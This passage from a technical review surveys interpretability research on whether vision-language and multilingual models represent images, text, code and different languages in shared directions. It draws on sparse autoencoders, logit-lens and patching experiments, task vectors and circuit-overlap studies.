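On CLIP's embeddings, standard autoencoders again produced modality scores near 0 and 1, while matching pursuit produced many in between. The researchers saw similar results in SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They hypothesize that first removing modality-specific information exposes the shared structure, as in the example.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a small added reward for using the same features on an image and its caption. They reasoned that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same average squared activation in each. Such a reward could create shared features where none exist. In synthetic data whose image and text directions differed, however, it made no difference to how well the autoencoder recovered the true features. When the directions were identical, it raised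 the accuracy of the recovered activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52.

They then analysed six models from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families. With the reward, most features were active for both modalities, and a few very strong one-modality features accounted for most of the gap. Without the reward, shared features in CLIP ViT-B/32, the smaller of two CLIP models, contributed 0.33 times as much to image-text alignment as one-modality features. With it, they contributed 4.2 times as much. In SigLIP 2, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 1.5. Reconstruction was about as good with the reward as without it.

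Removing features is a more independent test, because the reward does not directly determine its result. Without the one-modality features, the gap nearly closed, and retrieval recall changed by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models. In the sixth, CLIP ViT-B/32, recall fell by 0.125, so some of that model's one-modality features helped match images with captions. The researchers also ran these tests on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which left out 12% to 26% of the variance in the original embeddings.

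The count of shared features is just as sensitive to method in models that generate text. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) labelled 2,291 features as text, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal in the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. The multimodal count ranged from 23 to 223, depending on how similar a feature's visual and textual descriptions had to be. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) increased the proportion of features with consistent meanings in both modalities in Qwen2.5-VL, also a vision-language model, by changing only the autoencoder's training penalty.

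### One concept, two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split is real, and that shared dictionaries conceal it. In their model, an image embedding $x$ and its caption's embedding $y$ contain the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$, but each concept may have a different direction in each modality:

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

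If $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ differ, an autoencoder with enough features reconstructs the embeddings best by learning both directions. If the reward for alignment is strong enough, the autoencoder instead learns only their average direction, which loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared length, where $\rho$ is the cosine between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the directions differ by training separate autoencoders on images and captions for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. They then paired the features that tended to activate together on matching inputs. More strongly correlated pairs pointed in more similar directions, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 typically did not point in the same direction. In CLIP, two features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58 (about 55 degrees). Merging their directions would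 lose 21% of the concept's squared length. Two features for police officers had a cosine of 0.50 (60 degrees).

Some of this difference could come from training two autoencoders, since even two trained on the same embeddings do not learn identical features. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this variation on SigLIP 2. The average similarity between runs was only 0.16 across all features, but 0.92 among the 512 features that accounted for 99% of total activation. If the baseball features are among the frequently used ones, variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because their cosine of 0.58 is well below 0.92. The test is much less informative for rare concepts.

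Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, but that "concept" can be just the constant offset between words and photographs. In the four-point example, only this offset has different directions, and dog and car have the same directions in both modalities. The measured angles are therefore better evidence for their view than the proof is.

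Their remedy is to keep the two autoencoders separate and match their features afterwards. Using CLIP ViT-B/32, they searched for captions by comparing features instead of full embeddings. Separate autoencoders ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for one shared autoencoder and 4.7% after adding the alignment reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues. A different alignment penalty reached only 7.1%, but it classified 26.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, slightly more than the 25.1% for separate autoencoders.

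These results do not refute the shared-feature account. Lee and colleagues added the reward to an autoencoder that picks its features all at once, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit, which picks them one at a time. CLIP ViT-B/32 was also the only model in which removing features specific to one modality had clearly reduced retrieval. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns frequent concepts more strongly than rare ones. If so, a single model would contain some directions that nearly coincide and others that do not, and both accounts may be partly right.

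### What happens when a shared feature is edited

No later layers process a CLIP embedding, so an edit can change only what the embedding is close to. Adding a vector $v$ to an image embedding changes its dot product with any other embedding $e$ by exactly $v\cdot e$. For a concept with strength 1 that does not overlap with others, and the cosine of 0.58 measured for baseball, the accounts predict these changes before any rescaling:

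| Direction added to an image | Change in similarity to baseball captions | Change in similarity to baseball photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction shared by both modalities | 1 | 1 |
| Text direction, if the two differ | 1 | 0.58 |
| Image direction, if the two differ | 0.58 | 1 |

A text direction can therefore look perfectly shared if researchers compare the edited image only with captions. Comparing it with photographs would show that the edit has only 58% of the intended effect, and that most of the added vector points in directions that images do not use for baseball. The same would be true of the paired features of Papadimitriou and colleagues, with the cosine between partners in place of 0.58. If the text feature also distinguishes text from images, adding it would push the image towards the text region as well.

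Dhimoïla and colleagues tested edits of this kind by taking a caption that described the desired change and adding its embedding to an image's embedding. In their illustration, adding "is not red but blue" to a ruby should lead to a sapphire. Adding the caption's full embedding produced vectors unlike those of real images, with an out-of-distribution score of 0.97 in CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.99 in SigLIP 2. Adding only the caption's shared features lowered the scores to 0.77 and 0.61, which still distinguished the edited vectors from those of real images, and did not harm retrieval on a fashion benchmark.

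Lee and colleagues instead converted each edit from a text direction to an image direction. For each of 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature most associated with it, looked up the matching image feature, and added that feature's direction to the embeddings of 100 images without the object. The photographs nearest to the edited embeddings contained the object more reliably than when the directions came from a shared autoencoder trained with an alignment penalty.

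## One language model for languages, code, images and sound

A language model, unlike CLIP, has many layers after the point of an edit, so researchers can test whether those layers treat different kinds of input alike. Wu and colleagues ran the broadest set of such tests. Their semantic hub hypothesis is that a language model's early layers map different languages, code, images and sounds into one space, its middle layers compute in that space, and its last layers convert the result into the required output. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe integrates information from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses.

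Wu and colleagues used Llama-2, Llama-3 and two other language models for text and code, LLaVA and Chameleon for images, and SALMONN for sound, so no single model in the study handled every kind of data.

### Two inequalities and the logit lens

Let $h(x)$ be a middle-layer activation for input $x$. Let $y$ be an input of another type with the same meaning, such as a Chinese translation of an English sentence, and let $y'$ be an unrelated input of the same type as $y$. The hypothesis predicts relative alignment:

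$$\text{sim}(h(x), h(y)) > \text{sim}(h(x), h(y'))$$

It also predicts that the data type that dominated training, usually English, anchors the shared space. In an English-dominant model, the activation for a Chinese text should be closer to the next word in English than to the next word in Chinese:

$$\text{sim}(h(x), u_{\text{English}}) > \text{sim}(h(x), u_{\text{Chinese}})$$

Here $u$ is a token's output vector, which the model uses to score that token as a possible next word. If a text begins with the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the activation should be closer to the vector for "write" than to the vector for 写, the Chinese word for "write".

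Wu and colleagues tested anchoring with the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally takes the dot product of its last activation with every token's output vector and turns these scores into probabilities. Since activations have the same length at every layer, a researcher can do this early, at layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell(t) = \frac{e^{u_t\cdot h_\ell}}{\sum_s e^{u_s\cdot h_\ell}}$$

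The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers.

### Translations

Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added "This represents" after each sentence, in the sentence's own language, because the models tended to drift back to English after a complete Chinese sentence. The cosine similarity between the last-token activations for a sentence and its translation reached more than 0.8. Mismatched sentences were also fairly similar, but translations scored up to roughly 0.25 higher in the middle layers.

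The logit lens experiment used 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of Llama-3's 32 layers, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse on English text. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But in BLOOM too, the representations of translated sentences were more similar than those of mismatched sentences, so relative alignment between languages does not require a dominant language.

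Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had already found the English phase in Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One task gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked it to translate "fleur" (flower) into Chinese. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten.

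Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. They reject the view that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. They measured how strongly an activation lines up with the vocabulary's output vectors, compared with how strongly those vectors line up with each other. The figure was only about 20% until layer 70, so most of what the activation contained had little effect on the logit lens.

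In a hypothetical example, three coordinates record how strongly "flower" is the topic, which language to use (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and context that has no immediate effect on the next word. The output vector is (1, 0.5, 0) for "flower" and (0.6, −0.5, 0) for 花, the Chinese word for flower.

| Activation | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only: (2, 0, 5) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
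| Topic and an English signal: (2, 1, 5) | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| English signal only: (0, 1, 5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Topic and a Chinese signal: (2, −2, 5) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The first activation favours neither language, but the lens still makes "flower" about 2.2 times as probable as 花, because the English word's vector has a larger topic component. The context coordinate accounts for 86% of the activation's squared length but changes neither score. The third activation contains nothing about flowers and still satisfies the anchoring inequality, which is weak evidence about meaning because it only compares the English and Chinese versions of the same word. The results of Wendler and colleagues are stronger, because in the English phase the lens put most of the probability on very few tokens, including the correct English word.

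### Where the English comes from

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to separate an English signal from content. They studied sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. One layer at a time, they copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one. For comparison, they did the same with the activation from a successful translation of a different sentence.

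In six pairs of translation directions, the successful run was meant to produce English and the failing run another language. Copying the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one had only a modest effect at layer 15, but at layer 16 it usually made the model answer in English. The gain in chrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, was 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. Copying an activation from a different sentence gave nearly the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points. Adding one fixed vector, the average difference between successful and failing runs, worked just as well. So at this depth, the last token carries an instruction to write English that does not depend on what the sentence says.

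Content appeared one layer later. When both runs were translating into the same language, copying the matching sentence's activation at layer 17 improved the translation by 1.8 points, while copying another sentence's activation made it 2.4 points worse. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying an activation from a run in a language where the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question left accuracy near chance. The copied activation might have held only the letter of the chosen answer, so the test doesn't show that it held the meaning of the passage in a form common to both languages. The choice between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish was settled only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

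These results support, at least at the last token, the case in the table above where the activation has a separate English signal. They also add to the doubts about using sparse autoencoders to test what a model shares, because the English signal acted like a single direction but no set of autoencoder features reproduced its effect. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reviews an earlier patching study that also found that models encode language and concept separately and that researchers can change either one alone.

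The strength of the English phase depends on the model's training. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese task and found an English phase in both. The phase was generally weaker in the model trained on ordinary multilingual text than in the one trained only on parallel translations. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Qwen-3 turned towards English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese. By contrast, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models formed a shared space in their middle layers regardless of how much English was in their training data. Together with the results for BLOOM, this suggests that sharing between languages and closeness to English have different causes.

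Some researchers dispute that the shared space is neutral. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) studied longer, open-ended generation in Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, and concluded that the models reason in an English-centric way. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports that the lens's predictions for English and Swahili prompts about the same social concepts grew further apart with depth in Qwen-2.5-3B, and infers that the model builds the two along separate pathways. The lens cannot establish this either, because two activations could share most of their content and still be nearest to different words. But separate processing is more plausible for Swahili than for Chinese, because translations align less well in languages with little training data, according to the review in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*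 (2026).

### Arithmetic and code

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test of meaning than translation, because two expressions can have the same value without sharing any numbers. Wu and colleagues compared sums and products written in digits with ones written in English. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar activations, but this could be just because the model stores "5" near "five". That explanation doesn't work for pairs like "5+3" and "two plus six", which have no numbers in common. Activations were more similar within 13,293 such pairs than within 1.2 million pairs with different values.

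The evidence for anchoring in English was less clear for arithmetic. When Llama-3 had to supply the missing number in an expression such as "8=5+", the lens gave the digit and the English word for it similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the digit dominated. The English word never had the clear lead over the digit that English had over Chinese.

The code test used 6,923 commas inside Python lists. In Llama-2's middle layers, the lens scored "and" higher than the token that came next, as if the list were an English sentence. It also scored "and" higher than "or" and "not". However, "and" often follows a comma in English, so the result may reflect common wording rather than a shared representation of lists in code and prose.

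Function arguments are harder to explain in this way. In Python's `range(start, end)`, for example, a programmer replaces `start` and `end` with particular values. For 540 function arguments, Wu and colleagues tested whether the activation just before the argument was closer to the argument's name, such as "start", or to what the programmer had written. The name was closer for most of the early and middle layers. But whole functions and their English descriptions often did not have similar activations, which the researchers attribute to the loose and abstract relation between the two. The evidence for code therefore concerns anchoring, not relative alignment.

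They controlled for shared wording more strictly by comparing sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal notations of who did what to whom. In 2,233 cases they swapped the two names in the notation, which kept its vocabulary the same but made its meaning wrong. In most of the models, each sentence was still closer to the correct notation than to the swapped one, but BLOOM did little better than chance.

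### Images and sounds

Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions inside LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, and 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking" inside SALMONN. Matched pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in the middle layers of all three models, but the difference in cosine was only about 0.04 for images and 0.05 for sounds, compared with roughly 0.25 for translations. If mismatched pairs had a cosine of 0.50, a difference of 0.04 would mean an angle of 57 degrees between a photograph and its own caption, compared with 60 degrees for another photograph's caption. Text and images can be slightly aligned in this way and still occupy quite different regions, as they do in Chameleon.

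Wu and colleagues stress that, unlike CLIP's training, none of this training explicitly rewarded similarity between modalities. But LLaVA receives its images through CLIP's encoder, so Chameleon, which has no such encoder, is the better test of whether similarity arises without that reward.

The lens gave more specific results for individual image patches. When LLaVA received plain red, green, blue or black images, the nearest token in its whole vocabulary was the right colour word for up to just over 20% of patches. In photographs, its patches were closer to the name of the object they showed than to the name of a random object. In Chameleon, the object test gave a positive result at only one layer, and that result was not statistically significant.

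### Edits made with English words

Wu and colleagues also edited activations using vectors from English words and checked whether the output changed as the words' meaning would predict. Three of the edits had a definite right answer:

| Input | Vector from English | Intended change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 sums | Difference between "two" and "three", for example | "4=1+3" becomes "4=1+2+1" | Over 90% |
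| 159 function calls | "start" minus "end" | `range(end)` becomes `range(0, end)` | Up to 67% |
| 48 two-colour images | New colour minus old colour | The model names the new colour and the unedited one | Above 80% |

These are the best rates across the edit strengths or layers tested. Wu and colleagues tried to design each experiment so that merely making the model more likely to write the word used for the edit would not produce the required answer.

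In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers added the vector at the plus sign and counted the edit as successful if the model wrote the smaller number and then made up the difference with "+1". They take this as a sign that the edit changed the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "4=1+2", it can calculate the missing 1 from that text, so the "+1" may not come from the edit. The edit was also late, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2. The experiment is good evidence that a direction taken from number words also controls digits, but weaker evidence that number words and digits share a hub in the middle layers.

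The code edit is more persuasive on both counts. It was made at layer 17 of Llama-2, and the model had to output "0", which is neither of the words used for the edit. To produce it, later layers had to convert something like "a start value comes next" into the usual start value.

For images, the researchers gave Chameleon a picture with two plain colours, such as red and blue. At every position showing red, they replaced the activations from some layer onwards with the output vector for "green" minus the one for "red". They then asked the model which two colours the picture contained. They counted the edit as a success only if the model answered both "green" and "blue", because an edit that made it say "green" indiscriminately should also have changed its answer about the blue part. Four colours give 12 ordered pairs, each with two choices of colour to replace and two possible replacements,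 for a total of 48 cases.

This control shows that the effect depended on which positions were edited, but not that the model saw green there. The model could have treated those positions as the written word "green" and copied the word into its answer. Wu and colleagues reply that Chameleon has only ever processed complete images of 512 by 512 pixels, so an input that is half image and half text would be far outside its training. They add that they repeated the same vector at every patch and layer, unlike any real word. These points make it less likely that the model was reading a word, but they don't rule it out. A question that requires the colour without asking for its name would be a more decisive test. Wu and colleagues tried asking which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon-7B could not answer such questions even without an edit.

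The sound experiment did use a question of this kind. The researchers played SALMONN one of 1,000 animal sounds and asked whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the real animal. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal made "Yes" less likely, and the reverse made it more likely. Neither a bias towards the animal's name nor general damage to the activation would explain both changes. But the effect was small. The average probability of "Yes" stayed between roughly 0.57 and 0.73 in all conditions, so "Yes" remained the more likely answer on average even when the edit pointed to a non-mammal.

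Edits across languages gave the weakest results, although languages had shown the strongest similarity. Wu and colleagues had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts while adding the difference between its layer-17 activations for "Good" and "Bad", or for the equivalent words in the text's language. They chose activations over output vectors because the output vectors of translated words may already be aligned, which would let the edit succeed without any shared processing. A classifier then scored the sentiment of the continuations:

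| Text | No edit | Positive, English words | Positive, same language | Negative, English words | Negative, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.152 |

The researchers describe steering across languages as consistently successful, but all four changes that the English words produced were smaller than the standard deviation over ten runs, which was between 0.022 and 0.040. The positive Chinese words lowered the score. The clearest effect was in Llama-2, where negative English words reduced the score of Spanish texts from 0.144 to 0.097. In Llama-3, neither English words nor words in the text's own language worked very well, which is the main reason the two performed about equally.

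The successful edits are evidence that later layers respond to directions derived from English when the input is code, an image or a sound. LLaVA's colour patches are some evidence that images themselves move the activations in those directions, but the evidence for this is weak in Chameleon, the model in which the colour edit succeeded.

### Features shared across languages and images

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images of it, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text.

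Training the autoencoder without images matters because autoencoders trained on CLIP's images and captions tended to assign each modality its own features. An autoencoder that never receives images cannot learn features specific to them. If one of its features is active for an image, the image's activation must have a component that the feature picks up, so some directions found in text carry over to images. But without images in the training data, the method cannot be used to measure how much of the image representation lies in directions that are absent from text activations.

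A feature's name can also make it sound more specific than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is named for the inputs that activate it most strongly, but most of the inputs that activate it at all have nothing to do with the bridge. A feature that responds strongly to both a photograph and a description of the bridge may therefore represent something broader than the bridge in both images and text.

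Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a common mechanism, though only across languages. They approximated the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features and traced how these affected one another when the model completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and features that track the language then determined whether the output was "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

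They then changed parts of this process. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they substituted features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym edit took effect only when the synonym features were activated at about four times their normal level, but this threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the same components handle the operation in each.

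The tracing is incomplete because the step from "opposite" to "large" works partly by changing where the model's attention goes, which the method cannot trace. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also found that multilingual features act more directly on English output words than on those of other languages, which rely more on language-specific features. This agrees with the English default that Qian and Scherrer later found by patching.

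To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in each and 40 of them are the same, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, but *A theory of platonic representations in language models* reports that other studies also found stronger alignment with more training and greater capacity.

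*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models reuse mechanisms for sentence structure across languages, and reuse them more between languages with similar grammar. The amount of training data made little difference to how much was shared. A model can therefore use the same components for one pair of languages and largely separate ones for another, even when both pairs pass through the same layers.

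## Language models given image input

Most vision-language models start from a language model already trained on text. Developers add a vision encoder and a projector, then train some or all of the parts on images paired with text. In this design, called an adapter architecture, the language model already has directions and components for concepts such as dogs, colours and capital cities before it receives any images. Training on images can reuse these or add new ones.

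### From patches to tokens

With $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $f$ for the language model, the design is:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = f\big([\,P(E(\text{image}))\,;\ \text{emb}(\text{question})\,]\big)$$

Here emb looks up the vectors of the question's tokens, and the semicolon joins the two lists. Training minimises the usual text-prediction loss, $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image})$, where $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer. Unlike CLIP's loss, this loss does not directly reward similarity between image and text vectors.

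The projector can be very simple. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a model in which a single linear layer connects a frozen encoder to a frozen language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector with 50 million parameters to connect an encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only the projector and left the language model unchanged.

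Adding the images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images from many academic subjects, from 42.3% to 56.8%. On questions that required comparing several images, accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.6%, perhaps because the training data had only one image per conversation. After further training on 1,000 examples of matching points between images, again with the language model frozen, accuracy on that task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. Some of the weaknesses therefore lay in the projector, and the text-only model could already use the information needed for this task once the projector supplied it in a suitable form.

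### What the image tokens resemble

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked which text activations the image tokens resemble. They ran almost three million captions through each language model and stored the activation of every word at several layers. They then found the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to each image token. For example, a patch showing a tall building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories".

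The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five words fitted the patch or the rest of the image. At least one word was judged to fit for 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 models and all layers. The share was only 24% with the logit lens, and 32% when the researchers compared image tokens with the model's input vectors for words. The logit lens results for LLaVA and Chameleon in the semantic hub study may therefore understate how closely image tokens correspond to text.

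Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector in nine of the 15 models. Three of these nine used DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, and most of the image tokens in those three also passed the test. This kind of match therefore doesn't require training the encoder on captions or the language model on images. However, the DINOv2 models described images less accurately, averaging 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP.

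Image tokens entering the first layer best matched text activations from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. The projector seems to map patches to something like the meaning of a word in context, skipping the stage where the model works out that meaning from letters and neighbouring words. The test measures relative alignment, since the nearest text activation may still be further away than every other image token. The judging was also lenient, because one suitable word out of five was enough.

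Lee, O'Neill and colleagues compared the positions of image and text tokens more directly in GLM-5.2. The cosine between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. The two modalities move towards a common region, but a large component shared by all late activations could produce the same increase without any closer match in meaning.

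The content itself seems to be present much earlier. The logit lens decoded patches showing a dog on grass as "grass" in the early layers and as "dog" only from the middle of the network. A Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at a given layer would affect the final score for each word, decoded the same patches as "dog" from layer 12. A linear probe on the projector's output ranked a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time, and the language model's 78 layers improved this figure by at most three points. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the encoder and projector supply the concepts and the language model translates them into its vocabulary. The probe result supports this only for distinguishing an object from its background, which is much easier than identifying the object.

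### One vector for a task

A model given the pairs "Greece: Athens" and "Italy: Rome" has to infer that it should name capitals. Earlier researchers found that in text-only models, one activation near the end of the prompt can hold this inferred task. Inserting this activation, called a task vector, into another prompt makes the model do the task without examples. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) describes related work that builds such vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads in the middle layers.

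Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector from text works on images. They gave a model five text examples and saved the activation $v$ at layer $\ell$ from the colon between the last input and its answer. They then gave it a new prompt containing only an image and a colon, such as the flag of France, and overwrote the colon's activation at the same layer:

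$$h'_{\ell,\text{colon}}(\text{image}) = v_{\ell,\text{colon}}(\text{text examples})$$

If $v$ encodes "name the capital" in a form that also works for images, the model should answer "Paris".

They used six tasks: a country's capital or currency, an animal's scientific name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. They chose the layer on 30 validation items per task and tested on 100 others, counting an answer as correct only if its first token matched exactly. The average accuracies on image queries were:

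| Source of the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Image examples in the prompt | not tested | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Vector from image examples | not tested | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 0.14. A single task vector computed from the text examples worked much better than including the same examples in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the image or repeated part of the input. They had presumably computed a usable task vector while reading the examples, but did not apply it to the image.

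In Idefics2, the text vector has a higher average score than image examples in the prompt only because of one task, naming young animals, where it scored 0.62 and the image examples scored 0.12. On the other five tasks, the text vector averaged 0.48 and the image examples 0.49. Whether text prompts fail also depends on the task. On three kinds of everyday question about photographs, such as the colour of a man's shirt, detailed text examples in Idefics2's prompt scored 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the text vector.

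Vectors also transferred from images to text. In Idefics2, a vector from image examples scored 0.42 on text queries, compared with 0.65 for one from text examples. Text examples gave better vectors for both kinds of query. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give noisier vectors because the model must recognise each image before inferring the task. If it misidentifies a flag, for instance, that example becomes misleading.

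An instruction such as "The capital city of the country:" also produced a usable vector, about as good as one derived from five examples. Such vectors could override the prompt. When the prompt contained one question about an image, patching in the vector for a different question made Idefics2 attempt the new question in 36% of cases, compared with 9% when the new question was put in the system prompt instead.

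Luo and colleagues also traced how the colon's activation develops in Idefics2. In roughly the first half of the layers, the logit lens returned a token standing for the colon. In the next 40%, it returned words related to the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals and "species" for scientific names, and in the last 10%, it returned the answer. The activation developed in the same way for text and image examples. In a two-dimensional plot of layer 23, task vectors clustered mostly by task, regardless of modality, but the activations of the example images remained largely separate from those of the example words.

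The patch moves an activation from one colon to another, so it avoids the usual problem of moving an activation from one modality's region into the other's. The experiment is good evidence that the model converts examples in either modality into a common form at this text token, but it does not test whether an image token and a word share a form.

### Different components for the same question

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examined which model components carry out a task when it is presented as text and when it is presented as an image. They wrote text and image versions of five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic with two numbers, finding the colour of an object from its position in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the counting task, the model received either a list such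 as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the same objects, and was asked how many there were of one kind. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B.

For each task and modality, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of components that can do the task almost as well as the full model. A component was an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron at a particular token position. Its importance was the effect of activation patching between two prompts with different answers on the model's preference for the right one. Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

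$$\text{importance} \approx \left| (a' - a) \cdot \text{average gradient} \right|$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations on the two prompts. The gradient, averaged over five steps between the prompts, measures how much a small change in $a$ changes the preference.

They then kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all others with those from the other prompt. If $D$ is the score for the right answer minus the score for the other one, the circuit's faithfulness is

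$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 in the full model, −4 when every activation comes from the other prompt, and 2.6 when only the circuit keeps its own activations. Then $F$ = 6.6/8, or about 0.83. The researchers chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. On average, that circuit contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

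Finally, they divided each circuit into three parts: components at the data (the image or the text describing it), at the question, and at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they divided the number of components found in both circuits by the number found in either, then corrected for chance. They also swapped parts between the circuits. For an image prompt, for example, they kept the text circuit's question components instead of the image circuit's.

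| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0% | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

The average overlap was 18%, which understates the share of components the circuits have in common. Suppose a model has 100 components and each circuit contains ten. If the circuits share four, the raw overlap is 4/16, or 25%. Chance alone would give about 5%, so the corrected score is 21%. A score of 18% therefore means that slightly fewer than four in ten components are shared, and 38% means nearly six in ten. Unequal circuit sizes lower the score further. If a text circuit with seven components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15, the score would be only 44%. Neither effect can explain the near-zero overlap at the data.

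The swaps also show that "separate circuits" is too strong a description of the question and answer parts. The components found with text were sufficient for image prompts, although the search on image prompts had mostly selected others. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. If several components can perform the same function, a search for the smallest sufficient set may select some for text and others for images because of small differences in their scores. At the data positions, however, the text components did not work on images at all.

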